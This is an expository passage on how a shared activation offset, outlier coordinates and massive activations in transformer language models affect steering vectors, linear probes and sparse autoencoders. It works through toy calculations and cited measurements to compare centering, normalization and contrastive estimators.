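# Mean-centering and normalization in steering vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

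## Shared offsets, outlier coordinates and the three methods they affect

Mean-centering and normalization are preprocessing steps for collections of vectors. Mean-centering subtracts an average vector from every vector. Normalization rescales the vectors, either all by one number, each by its own length, or coordinate by coordinate. Both are routine in statistics, but they need more thought in transformer language models. The vectors inside these models form a narrow cluster some distance from zero, and a handful of their coordinates are far larger than the rest. Steering vectors, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, three common tools for reading or changing what a model computes, all depend on averages, lengths or angles of these vectors. A component that every vector shares can therefore obscure the one a researcher is looking for.

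### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) write out the arithmetic for the Llama family of open models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block takes a rescaled copy of the token's current vector, computes an output and adds that output to the vector. The vector is therefore the initial token vector plus every block output so far, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Because blocks only add to the stream, a value added by an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

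An activation here means the whole residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. (Some papers use the word for a single number in that vector.) To find the offset of a layer, run the model on a reference data set, say a million tokens of ordinary text, and average the activations. With μ for this average, every activation x splits into two parts:

x = μ + δ

The deviation δ is how this token differs from the average μ, and the deviations average to zero over the reference set. One can split any data this way, but the split matters only when μ is long compared with δ. The split also depends on the reference set, since the average over English prose may differ from the average over Python code.

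Because the deviations δ average to zero, the mean squared length of x is the squared length of μ plus the mean squared length of δ. A long μ also makes all activations point in more similar directions. The usual measure of this is anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between activations of randomly chosen tokens. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

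### A toy data set

As a simple artificial example, suppose that activations have three independent coordinates and that half of the tokens belong to class A and half to class B. The *large coordinate* has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The *class coordinate* is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, plus noise of standard deviation 1. The *noise coordinate* is only noise, with standard deviation 1.

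| Coordinate | Mean | Variance | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 25 | 10,025 |
| Class | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 28 | 10,028 |

The variance of the class coordinate is 2 because the gap between the classes contributes 1 and the noise contributes 1. The offset, (100, 0, 0), has squared length 10,000, so it accounts for 10,000/10,028, or 99.7%, of the mean squared length. Any two tokens have a cosine similarity very close to 1, whatever their classes.

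Centering removes the offset, and the average cosine similarity drops to zero, but the variance doesn't change. The large coordinate still accounts for 25 of the total variance of 28, or 89%. The cosine similarity of two centered tokens therefore depends mostly on whether their large coordinates fall on the same side of 100, which is unrelated to class.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separate the two problems in the same way. A coordinate that is large but constant adds a constant to cosine similarity, so the *differences* between pairs of tokens depend on the other coordinates. A coordinate with mean zero and a huge variance would not affect anisotropy but would still determine which pairs look similar. In real models, a coordinate can have both a large mean and a large variance. The numbers in the toy data are not exaggerated. In the last layer of XLNet, a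 transformer from 2019, they found one coordinate with a mean of 180, while the others had a standard deviation of 0.77.

### Three different means

"Subtracting the mean" can refer to three operations, and papers do not always specify which. For example, a class A token from the toy data has activation (104, 2, −1).

The *data-set mean* μ is the offset vector obtained by averaging each activation coordinate over tokens. Unless stated otherwise, centering means subtracting μ. For example, if μ is (100, 0, 0), centering turns (104, 2, −1) into (4, 2, −1).

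A *class mean* is a vector averaged only over tokens with some property. The mean of class A is (100, 1, 0), and subtracting it gives (4, 1, −1). This removes both the shared offset and the component that marks the class. The offset also cancels in the class mean minus the data-set mean, which is (0, 1, 0), and in the mean of class A minus the mean of class B, which is (0, 2, 0), but both differences keep the component that marks the class.

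The *coordinate mean* of a token is a single number, the average of its own entries. Here it is 105/3 = 35, and subtracting it from each entry gives (69, −33, −36). LayerNorm, the normalization step in many older transformers, subtracts the coordinate mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm as a substitute that needs less computation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. When the coordinate mean is zero, the two calculations give the same result. Both methods then multiply by learned scale factors, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned shift.

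LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each activation vector's own coordinates, which doesn't necessarily remove the offset that the vectors share. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that this subtraction is the same as deleting the part of the vector that lies along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1). That is one fixed direction out of thousands, and the shared offset may not lie close to it. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between activations and the uniform vector. In six of the models, the average angle before any normalization was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, so LayerNorm's subtraction had almost nothing to remove. In the seventh, GPT-2 XL, the average was 101 degrees.

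Activations can be orthogonal to the uniform vector and still have a huge offset. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector that points along a single coordinate makes an angle of 89.1 degrees with the uniform vector. The toy data are misleading on this point because they have only three coordinates. A value of 104 raises their coordinate mean to 35, but it would raise the mean of 4,096 coordinates by only 0.025. The normalization layers also act only on the copy of the residual stream that a block takes in, so the stream itself keeps its offset from layer to layer.

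### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

The residual stream has two kinds of extreme value, which call for different treatment. An *outlier coordinate* has a mean or variance far above the others' on most tokens. The large coordinate in the toy data is an example. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. A *massive activation* is an extreme value that also appears in a fixed coordinate, but on very few tokens.

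The second term, massive activations, comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a single value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B they found such values in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they found them only at the first token. They also looked for outlier coordinates using an older criterion, which requires a magnitude above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

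Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, use a stricter definition, under which a coordinate is an outlier when its median value over 50,000 text fragments falls within the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. The last layers of eight models had between 4 and 38 such coordinates, out of several thousand. The same layers had no massive activations, as one would expect if late blocks cancel them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks write massive activations into the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them by writing the opposite values.

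Massive activations and outlier coordinates distort averages differently. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest massive activation averages about −1,278, while a typical entry has magnitude 0.4. If the reference set consists of 4,096-token sequences and only the first token of each has this value, it shifts the mean of its coordinate by about 0.3, which is easy to overlook. The coordinate's standard deviation is still about 20, so dividing by it would shrink the coordinate to almost nothing on every ordinary token. With 128-token sequences, the shift in the mean grows to about 10. Leaving the first token out of the reference set removes both effects, but it does not fix an outlier coordinate, which is extreme on ordinary tokens too.

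Extreme values line up with single coordinates, which is surprising because every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through a full linear map. As Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to match, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. A large feature should therefore spread over many coordinates. To find the cause, they trained a 200-million-parameter model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned as well as the ordinary model, and the extreme coordinates vanished from the stream but remained inside the layers. They ruled out LayerNorm, considered numerical rounding unlikely, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and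 so depends on the choice of coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a later result consistent with this explanation, in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid the effect lacks the usual outliers. The alignment matters for preprocessing because coordinate-by-coordinate corrections catch these outliers only when they sit in single coordinates.

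### Where an offset enters each method

A *steering vector* v changes a model's behaviour when one adds it to activations during generation:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. Researchers commonly compute v by averaging activations over examples of the behaviour they want, so v includes the shared offset. In the toy data, the average for class A is (100, 1, 0). Adding a multiple of it moves activations 100 units along the large coordinate for every unit along the class coordinate. A contrastive vector is the mean of examples with the property minus the mean of examples without it, and the subtraction cancels the offset.

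A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. It computes a score

s = w·x + b

from a weight vector w and an intercept b, and the sign of the score gives the class. Replacing x by μ + δ turns the score into w·δ + (w·μ + b). The offset contributes a constant, the same for every token, and the intercept can cancel it. Take w = (0.02, 1, 0). The offset adds 2 to every score, and b = −2 takes it away again. Without an intercept, the same weights would give class B an average score of +1 and put most of its tokens in class A.

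A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In a common form it computes

h = ReLU(E(x − d) + e) and x̂ = Dh + d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, with a row of the matrix E as its encoder direction and a column of D as its decoder direction. The vector e is an encoder bias. The vector d is the decoder bias, a constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. (Some versions do not subtract it at the input.) Training reduces the squared error between x and the reconstruction x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. The offset enters through the squared error. On the toy data, an SAE that output (100, 0, 0) for every token and ignored the input would already account for 99.7% of the mean squared length. The decoder bias can supply that constant. If it does not, latents have to, and they have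 to do so on nearly every token.

### The preprocessing steps and what they preserve

The last column of this table shows the large coordinate's share of the mean squared length in the toy data after each step. μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i.

| Step | Formula | Leaves unchanged | Large coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | everything | 99.97% |
| Centering | x − μ | differences and distances between activations, all variances | 89% |
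| Scalar normalization | x / c | angles, ratios of lengths, each coordinate's share | 99.97% |
| Per-token normalization | x / ‖x‖ | the direction of each activation | 99.97% |
| Standardization | (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | correlations between coordinates | 33% |
| Whitening | M(x − μ) | linear separability of classes | 33% |

Scalar normalization divides every activation of a layer by the same number c, often the root mean square length, which is about 100.1 here. This is useful when a training procedure has settings chosen for a certain scale. Because everything shrinks by the same factor, the offset stays just as large relative to the rest of the activation, and the gap between the class means falls from 2 to 0.02.

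In whitening, M is a matrix chosen so that the resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. M is not unique, because any rotation of whitened data is still white. Standardization also sets every coordinate's variance to 1, but it rescales each coordinate separately. In the toy data the coordinates are independent, so the two steps have the same effect. When two coordinates instead have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the data have variance 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. Standardization leaves this difference unchanged, while whitening makes both variances 1. But whitening also magnifies every direction in which the data hardly vary, including those that contain only noise.

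All the steps in the table except per-token normalization are invertible and apply the same linear map and shift to every activation. If a plane separates two classes before such a step, some plane separates them afterwards. A probe with an intercept can therefore represent the same set of decision rules before and after the step, though training may produce a different one.

Per-token normalization divides each activation by its own length. Up to a constant factor, this is RMSNorm without its learned scale, so a Llama block already receives its input in roughly this form. When normalization is combined with centering, the result depends on which comes first. Centering the example token and then normalizing it gives (0.87, 0.44, −0.22), and the large coordinate still dominates. Normalizing first gives (0.9998, 0.019, −0.010). Nearly all tokens then have almost the same large coordinate, because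 a deviation along the offset mostly changes the vector's length, which normalization removes. Centering after that leaves the class coordinate with about two thirds of the remaining variance. Normalizing first works here because the excess variance in the toy data lies along the offset. An outlier coordinate with mean zero would remain an outlier in either order.

### Origins in word vectors

The practice goes back to earlier word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, observed that the vectors in popular collections such as word2vec and GloVe share a large common mean. Even after centering, the vectors varied far more along a few directions than along the others. Their method therefore subtracts the mean, finds the top few principal components (the directions of greatest variance), and subtracts each vector's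 projection onto them. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) writes out these steps in matrix form. Mu and Viswanath report that the method improved off-the-shelf word vectors on word-level tests such as word similarity and grouping words into categories.

After centering, the top principal component of the toy data is the large coordinate. Removing it raises the class coordinate's share of the variance from 2/28, or 7%, to two thirds. This helps only because the large coordinate is unrelated to the class. If the classes had differed along it, removing it would have erased that difference.

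In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues credited Mu and Viswanath and applied their idea to steering vectors. They subtracted the mean but did not remove the top components. Omitting that step matters less for an average over many tokens, because deviations along the large coordinate tend to cancel, though not completely. With 100 independent class A tokens from the toy data, the average minus the data-set mean has a typical error of 0.5 along the large coordinate, compared with a signal of 1 along the class coordinate.

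## Measuring the offset and the outliers, and what removing them costs

Four checks show which of these problems a set of activations has. A researcher can run them on a few thousand tokens per layer before choosing any preprocessing:

1. *Offset share:* the squared length of the data-set mean divided by the mean squared length of the activations, ‖μ‖² / E‖x‖². (E stands for the average over the reference set.)
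2. *Anisotropy:* the average cosine similarity, E[cos(x, y)], over random pairs of tokens x and y.
3. *Coordinate contributions:* cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖). The average of that term over random pairs is the part of the anisotropy that comes from coordinate i.
4. *Length ratio:* the length of the longest activation divided by the median length.

A high offset share or a high anisotropy indicates a shared offset. The coordinate contributions, which Timkey and van Schijndel introduced, indicate whether the offset lies in a few outlier coordinates. A high length ratio indicates massive activations. None of these four measures detects a coordinate with mean zero and a moderately large variance, so listing the variance of each coordinate is also useful.

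### How the checks are related

Suppose that all activations have the same length r. The cosine similarity of two tokens is then x·y / r². If the two tokens are independent draws from the reference set, the average of x·y is μ·μ, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Therefore

E[cos(x, y)] = ‖μ‖² / r²

which is the offset share. Coordinate i contributes μᵢ² / r². In the toy data this gives 10,000/10,028 = 0.997, all of it from the large coordinate.

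Real activations differ in length. The same argument then applies to the activations after per-token normalization:

E[cos(x, y)] = ‖E[x / ‖x‖]‖²

So we can compute the anisotropy without sampling pairs, by scaling every activation to length 1, averaging them, and squaring the length of the result. With n tokens, this overestimates the anisotropy by at most 1/n. For the toy data the exact value is 0.9997, a little above 0.997, because deviations along the offset change an activation's length but hardly change its direction.

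The offset share and the anisotropy diverge when a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Suppose one toy token in every 128 is the first token of a text and has the activation (100, 0, 2000), which imitates a massive activation in the noise coordinate.

| Check | Toy data | With first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Offset share | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Anisotropy | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| Contribution of the large coordinate | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
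| Contribution of the noise coordinate | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Length ratio | about 1.2 | about 20 |

The first tokens quadruple the mean squared length, from 10,028 to about 41,300, so the offset share drops to a quarter even though the other tokens are unchanged. Anisotropy barely changes because it weights every token equally. An offset share far below the anisotropy is therefore a sign that the sample contains a few very long tokens. These tokens barely affect the coordinate contributions. The noise coordinate contributes 0.00006 even though it contains values of 2,000.

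### Estimating the mean

The first tokens also move the estimated mean from (100, 0, 0) to (100, 0, 15.6). Centering with that mean would leave every ordinary token about 15.6 units from zero in the third coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1. The average cosine similarity between ordinary tokens would then be about 0.9, when it should be zero.

One remedy is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Every activation pulls on it with the same force, however far away it is, whereas an activation's pull on the ordinary mean grows with distance. In the toy data, the first tokens shift the geometric median by less than 0.1. But finding it takes an iterative procedure, and in skewed data it differs from the mean even without extreme tokens, so deviations from it don't average to zero. When the extreme tokens are easy to identify, it is simpler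 to leave them out and take an ordinary mean.

Massive activations usually occur at predictable tokens, though which tokens depends on the model. Sun and colleagues (2024) found them only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 also have them at delimiters and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Fine-tuning for chat mostly left their positions and values the same, but in Mixtral-8x7B it removed them from the line break. Adding a special start-of-text token moved some of them in Mixtral and none in the two smaller LLaMA2 models. A cutoff on the length of the activation vector is therefore a safer way to find them than a fixed list of tokens.

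Each layer needs its own mean because every block adds to the residual stream. Massive activations also appear abruptly, in the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B, and then stay nearly constant until the last few layers. If a researcher identifies the extreme tokens at a middle layer and excludes them at every layer, each layer's mean averages the same tokens.

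The best text for computing the mean depends on the purpose. Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to approximate the average over a model's training data, so they used 200 passages of fewer than 500 tokens each from an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training set. Someone who studies only legal contracts might prefer a mean over contracts, since subtracting a general mean would leave in whatever all contracts share. A comparison between groups needs one mean for all groups, since subtracting each group's own mean would erase the average difference between them. Training and test data also need a shared mean.

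The expected squared error of a mean over n independent tokens is the total variance divided by n. The toy data have a total variance of 28, so 2,800 tokens give a typical error of 0.1, a tenth of the distance from the data-set mean to either class mean. Including first tokens raises the total variance to about 31,000, so the same 2,800 tokens give a typical error of 3.3, in addition to the shift of 15.6.

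Tokens from one passage resemble each other, so a thousand tokens from one article give a less accurate estimate of the mean than a thousand from a hundred articles. One way to check the estimate is to split the documents in half and compute a mean from each half. The distance between the two means is roughly twice the error of the mean over all the documents, and it should be small compared with the effect under study.

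### Measurements in language models

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced anisotropy as a measure for language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. In the later layers, two random words were almost as similar as two occurrences of the same word in different contexts. These results suggested that anisotropy was a property of the whole space, with every activation inside a narrow cone.

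Timkey and van Schijndel showed that the cone lies along very few axes. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia, in sequences of 128 tokens, through four models with 768 coordinates each, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. They also tested whether the *variation* in cosine similarity came from the same coordinates by deleting the top coordinates, recomputing every similarity, and calculating r², the proportion of variance in the original similarities that the new ones explain. The table shows one late layer per model, with two collections of static word vectors for comparison.

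| Model (layer) | Anisotropy | Share from top coordinate | r² without top 1 | r² without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (12) | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT (11) | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa (12) | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet (11) | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT, deleting one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar. In GPT-2, the similarities persisted after deleting the top coordinate but not after deleting the top three, so this test should delete more than one. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without these coordinates, the results changed so much that they called the analyses extremely sensitive to the coordinates.

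Anisotropy varies a good deal among newer models. Jorgensen and colleagues measured it in four sizes of GPT-2, using all tokens of 44 short texts, and in GPT-J-6B, GPT-NeoX-20B, and Llama-2 7B and 13B, using the first 100 tokens of 50 web texts. Every GPT-2 model had an offset in the residual stream at all layers, though in the two largest it started small and grew over the first few layers. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were also strongly anisotropic. Anisotropy was much lower in both Llama-2 models, though not zero. These samples are small, but the model families differed widely.

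The same two Llama-2 models have massive activations, so low anisotropy does not rule out extreme outliers. This agrees with the toy calculation, in which a value of 2,000 on one token in 128 added almost nothing to the average cosine.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that the largest absolute value in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, the largest absolute value rose gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the last layers. A single principal component explained at least 90% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-6.9B and three sizes of GPT-2, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,051 of its 4,096 components.

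The low maximum for Llama-3-8B is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding of massive activations in that model, since they count an activation as massive only if its magnitude exceeds 100. The sampling may explain the difference. Li and Subramani kept only activations at nouns, verbs and adjectives in full sentences. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a special token at the start of the text, so if they used that default, their sample excluded the first position. The tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 normally add no such token, so the samples for those models would include some first words.

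The same detail could explain part of the difference in principal components. In the toy data with first tokens, the top component is the noise coordinate, which has 99.9% of the total variance. Without them, it is the large coordinate, which has 89%. One token per sequence can make a layer look one-dimensional, so it makes sense to repeat the count without the first position before drawing conclusions about how a model compresses information.

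### What massive activations do in the model

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations serve a function in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B or are just a by-product of training. At the layer where the massive activations first appear, they overwrote only those values, at most four per text in the 7B model, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They set the values either to zero or to their individual averages over 100 texts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

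| Massive activations | 7B perplexity (WikiText) | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity (WikiText) | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their own mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero destroyed the models' performance on these five tests, where random guessing would score about 40%. As a control, the researchers zeroed an equal number of median-sized values, which had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also made almost no difference, so the models depend on them only as constants. Their values also vary little across texts. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest one averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6.

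Sun and colleagues' explanation involves normalization and attention. An attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token from its normalized activation. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines a weight. The weights over all available tokens sum to 1, and the block outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors.

When a token has massive activations, those entries almost entirely determine the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by. In LLaMA2-13B, which has 5,120 coordinates, the two massive values make the root mean square about 21. A typical entry of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02, and the normalized activation is nearly the same sparse vector whatever the word was. The key and value computed from it are therefore nearly constant too.

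The resulting key matches most queries better than other keys do, so later tokens give it most of their attention. This pattern is called an attention sink. Attention weights must sum to 1, so each token has to attend to something even when other tokens hold little information relevant to it. The sink token's value vector is almost the same every time, so the block in effect adds a learned constant to its output.

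To test this account, Sun and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on about two billion tokens. In one model, every attention head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. This model had the same perplexity as the standard one but no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra key. Another model instead had an extra learned token at the start of each text, and it still developed massive activations. So the standard architecture seems to use these tokens to store a constant that it can't store elsewhere. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with larger models.

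The researchers conjecture that the first token is a convenient place for the massive values because every later token can attend to it, and that delimiters are suitable because they carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little. They also suggest that the early layers may pass on that meaning before the massive values appear.

The zeroing result covers two models from one family, but vision transformers, which process image patches instead of tokens, behave similarly. In one version of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, zeroing the two largest massive activations greatly reduced image classification accuracy, while setting each to its mean changed accuracy very little.

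At the layers where a token has massive activations, it holds little information about the text, so researchers lose little by leaving it out of a reference set or a sparse autoencoder's training data.

### What outlier coordinates do

The evidence on outlier coordinates is more mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates one at a time in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed, using KL divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Zeroing an outlier coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its contribution to cosine similarity.

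This does not contradict the collapse of LLaMA2. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened near the end of the network, where few or no blocks remain to use the coordinate. They also zeroed the coordinate's learned scale and shift in LayerNorm, which are applied after the division by the token's standard deviation, so the outlier had already affected the scale of all the other coordinates. The test shows how much the later computation uses the coordinate itself, but not what would happen if the value had never been in the stream.

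Other studies found larger effects. Sun and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Kovaleva and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, that found a few unusually large LayerNorm weights in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. Setting these weights to zero severely damaged the models. But the coordinate in LLaMA2-13B, number 2100, is one of the two that contain its massive activations. The damage to that model could come from the massive activations, and if so, it isn't evidence about outlier coordinates in the narrower sense.

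Some outlier coordinates carry information. In the models Timkey and van Schijndel studied, they responded strongly to periods and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues traced the outlier coordinates of the last layer to a heuristic of predicting frequent words, which the other coordinates can override when the context requires it. A probe for punctuation, position or word frequency might therefore need coordinates whose removal would help a sentiment probe.

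Correcting for the offset and the outliers helps when measuring similarity of meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosine similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. Standardization worked best, improving the agreement nearly everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting only the data-set mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had very large variance. Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each activation's entries with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardization.

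The last layers had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, but after these corrections they did about as well as the middle layers, or better. They already contained the information, but the uncorrected similarity measure did not reflect it.

### Subtracting a mean and deleting it from the model

In that experiment, the researchers subtracted the mean from stored copies of the activations, so the model never received the corrected versions. Adding the saved mean back undoes the subtraction. By contrast, subtracting the mean from the residual stream while the model runs changes the input to every later block.

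In the toy data, RMSNorm without its learned scale divides the class A token (104, 2, −1) by 60, so the next block receives 0.03 in the class coordinate. If we first subtract the data-set mean, the activation is (4, 2, −1), RMSNorm divides it by 2.6, and the block receives 0.76. The class signal is now 23 times as strong, although the subtraction did not change the class coordinate. A block whose weights fit the small value would probably respond very differently to the large one. A shared offset can therefore affect the model's computation even if no block uses it directly, because it changes the scale of every other coordinate.

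Centering activations while the model runs would not remove massive activations either. In the most extreme coordinate of LLaMA2-13B, with 4,096-token sequences, subtracting the dataset mean of about −0.3 changes the first token's value from −1,277.5 to −1,277.2. The values for all other tokens also shift by about 0.3, nearly the size of a typical entry.

The same numbers matter when testing whether a model uses a component. A common method is to replace the component with its mean and see whether performance drops. Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its mean at that kind of token, −1,277.5, and the model worked as before. Replacing it with its mean over the data set, −0.3, would be almost the same as setting it to zero, and the model would presumably collapse. Both procedures are called mean replacement, so readers can interpret such a result only if the study states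 which tokens went into the mean.

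## Computing a steering vector: raw, mean-centered and contrastive

Researchers compute steering vectors from stored activations, so subtracting a mean at this stage does not affect the model. Three estimators are common. The *raw mean*, m₁, is the average activation over examples of the target property. A *mean-centered vector* is m₁ minus a general mean μ, usually taken over ordinary text. A *contrastive vector* is m₁ minus m₀, where m₀ is the average activation over examples without the property.

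| Estimator | Formula | Toy data | Cosine with the class direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | m₁ | (100, 1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Mean-centered | m₁ − μ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Contrastive | m₁ − m₀ | (0, 2, 0) | 1 |

The raw means of class A and class B have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so steering towards A would add practically the same vector as steering towards B.

The mean-centered and contrastive vectors point the same way here, and this doesn't depend on the classes being equally common. If a fraction p of the reference tokens belongs to class A and the rest to class B, then μ = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, and

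m₁ − μ = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The fraction p changes only the vector's length. But reference text is rarely a mixture of the same two sets of examples. When it contains other material, the two estimators can point in different directions.

### The assumptions behind mean-centering

Jorgensen and colleagues justify mean-centering with a simple model of the activations in a target data set:

xᵢ = aᵢf + b + vᵢ

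Here f is the direction of the concept, aᵢ is how strongly example i expresses it, b is the offset that all activations share, and vᵢ is everything else about the example. Averaging over many examples gives āf + b if the vᵢ are independent and average to zero. The mean over general text approximates b, and subtracting it leaves āf.

General text usually contains a little of the concept too, so its mean is closer to b + a₀f for some small a₀. This is harmless because subtracting this mean leaves (ā − a₀)f, a shorter vector in the same direction.

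Errors in other directions matter much more. Suppose the target examples average (100, 1, 0) as before, but the large coordinate averages 97 in the reference set, perhaps because that set contains more code. The mean-centered vector is then (3, 1, 0), and its cosine with the class direction is 0.32. The reference mean is off by only 3%, but that error is three times as long as the concept's component. Collecting more text of the same kind would not help, because the average would still be 97.

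Treating first tokens inconsistently can distort the steering vector even more. In the toy data with massive activations, first tokens shift the reference mean by 15.6 in the noise coordinate. Excluding them from only the target average gives a steering vector of (0, 1, −15.6), with a cosine of 0.06.

The other assumption, that the vᵢ average to zero, fails whenever the target examples have something in common besides the concept. For example, two hundred sports stories also share whatever marks them as stories, and this remains after both averaging and subtracting a general mean.

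### Why centering cannot change a contrastive vector

Take any constant vector c and subtract it from every activation in both classes. The class means become m₁ − c and m₀ − c, and their difference is

(m₁ − c) − (m₀ − c) = m₁ − m₀

The result is exact for any number of examples and any c, including a badly estimated mean or one computed on the wrong text. Centering the data before computing a contrastive vector is therefore unnecessary but harmless.

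The proof requires subtracting the same c from both classes, since centering each class on its own mean would reduce the vector to zero. It also covers only subtraction. Dividing each activation by its own length before averaging, or each coordinate by its standard deviation, generally changes the result.

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate text and images with the same weights. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, two random activations from the same modality had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation had 0.65. The researchers therefore rescaled average activations to unit length and subtracted the overall mean before comparing them. They noted in passing that this centering doesn't affect the steering vectors, because the mean cancels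 out.

Their data also show that an offset can cancel without being shared by all of the model's activations. The average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences, so images and text occupy separate regions. Subtracting sad images from happy images removes whatever all the images share, and subtracting sad sentences from happy sentences does the same for text. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Subtracting sad sentences from happy images would have left the whole gap between images and text in the vector.

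Contrastive vectors were in use before anyone gave this as a reason for them. An early method called ActAdd subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", because its developers had found that paired subtractions preserved the model's abilities better. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, proposed that such a subtraction does more than one job:

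(love + offset) − (hate + offset) = love − hate

Subtracting the hate vector from the love vector removes the offset and also adds a push away from hate. If love and hate are not exact opposites, that push is a second intervention, which the researcher may not want. Mean-centering removes the offset without adding it.

### What centering changed in experiments

Jorgensen and colleagues used the logit lens to see what their vectors represented. The logit lens multiplies a vector by the matrix that normally converts a model's final activation into a score for each vocabulary token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote most if it reached the output directly.

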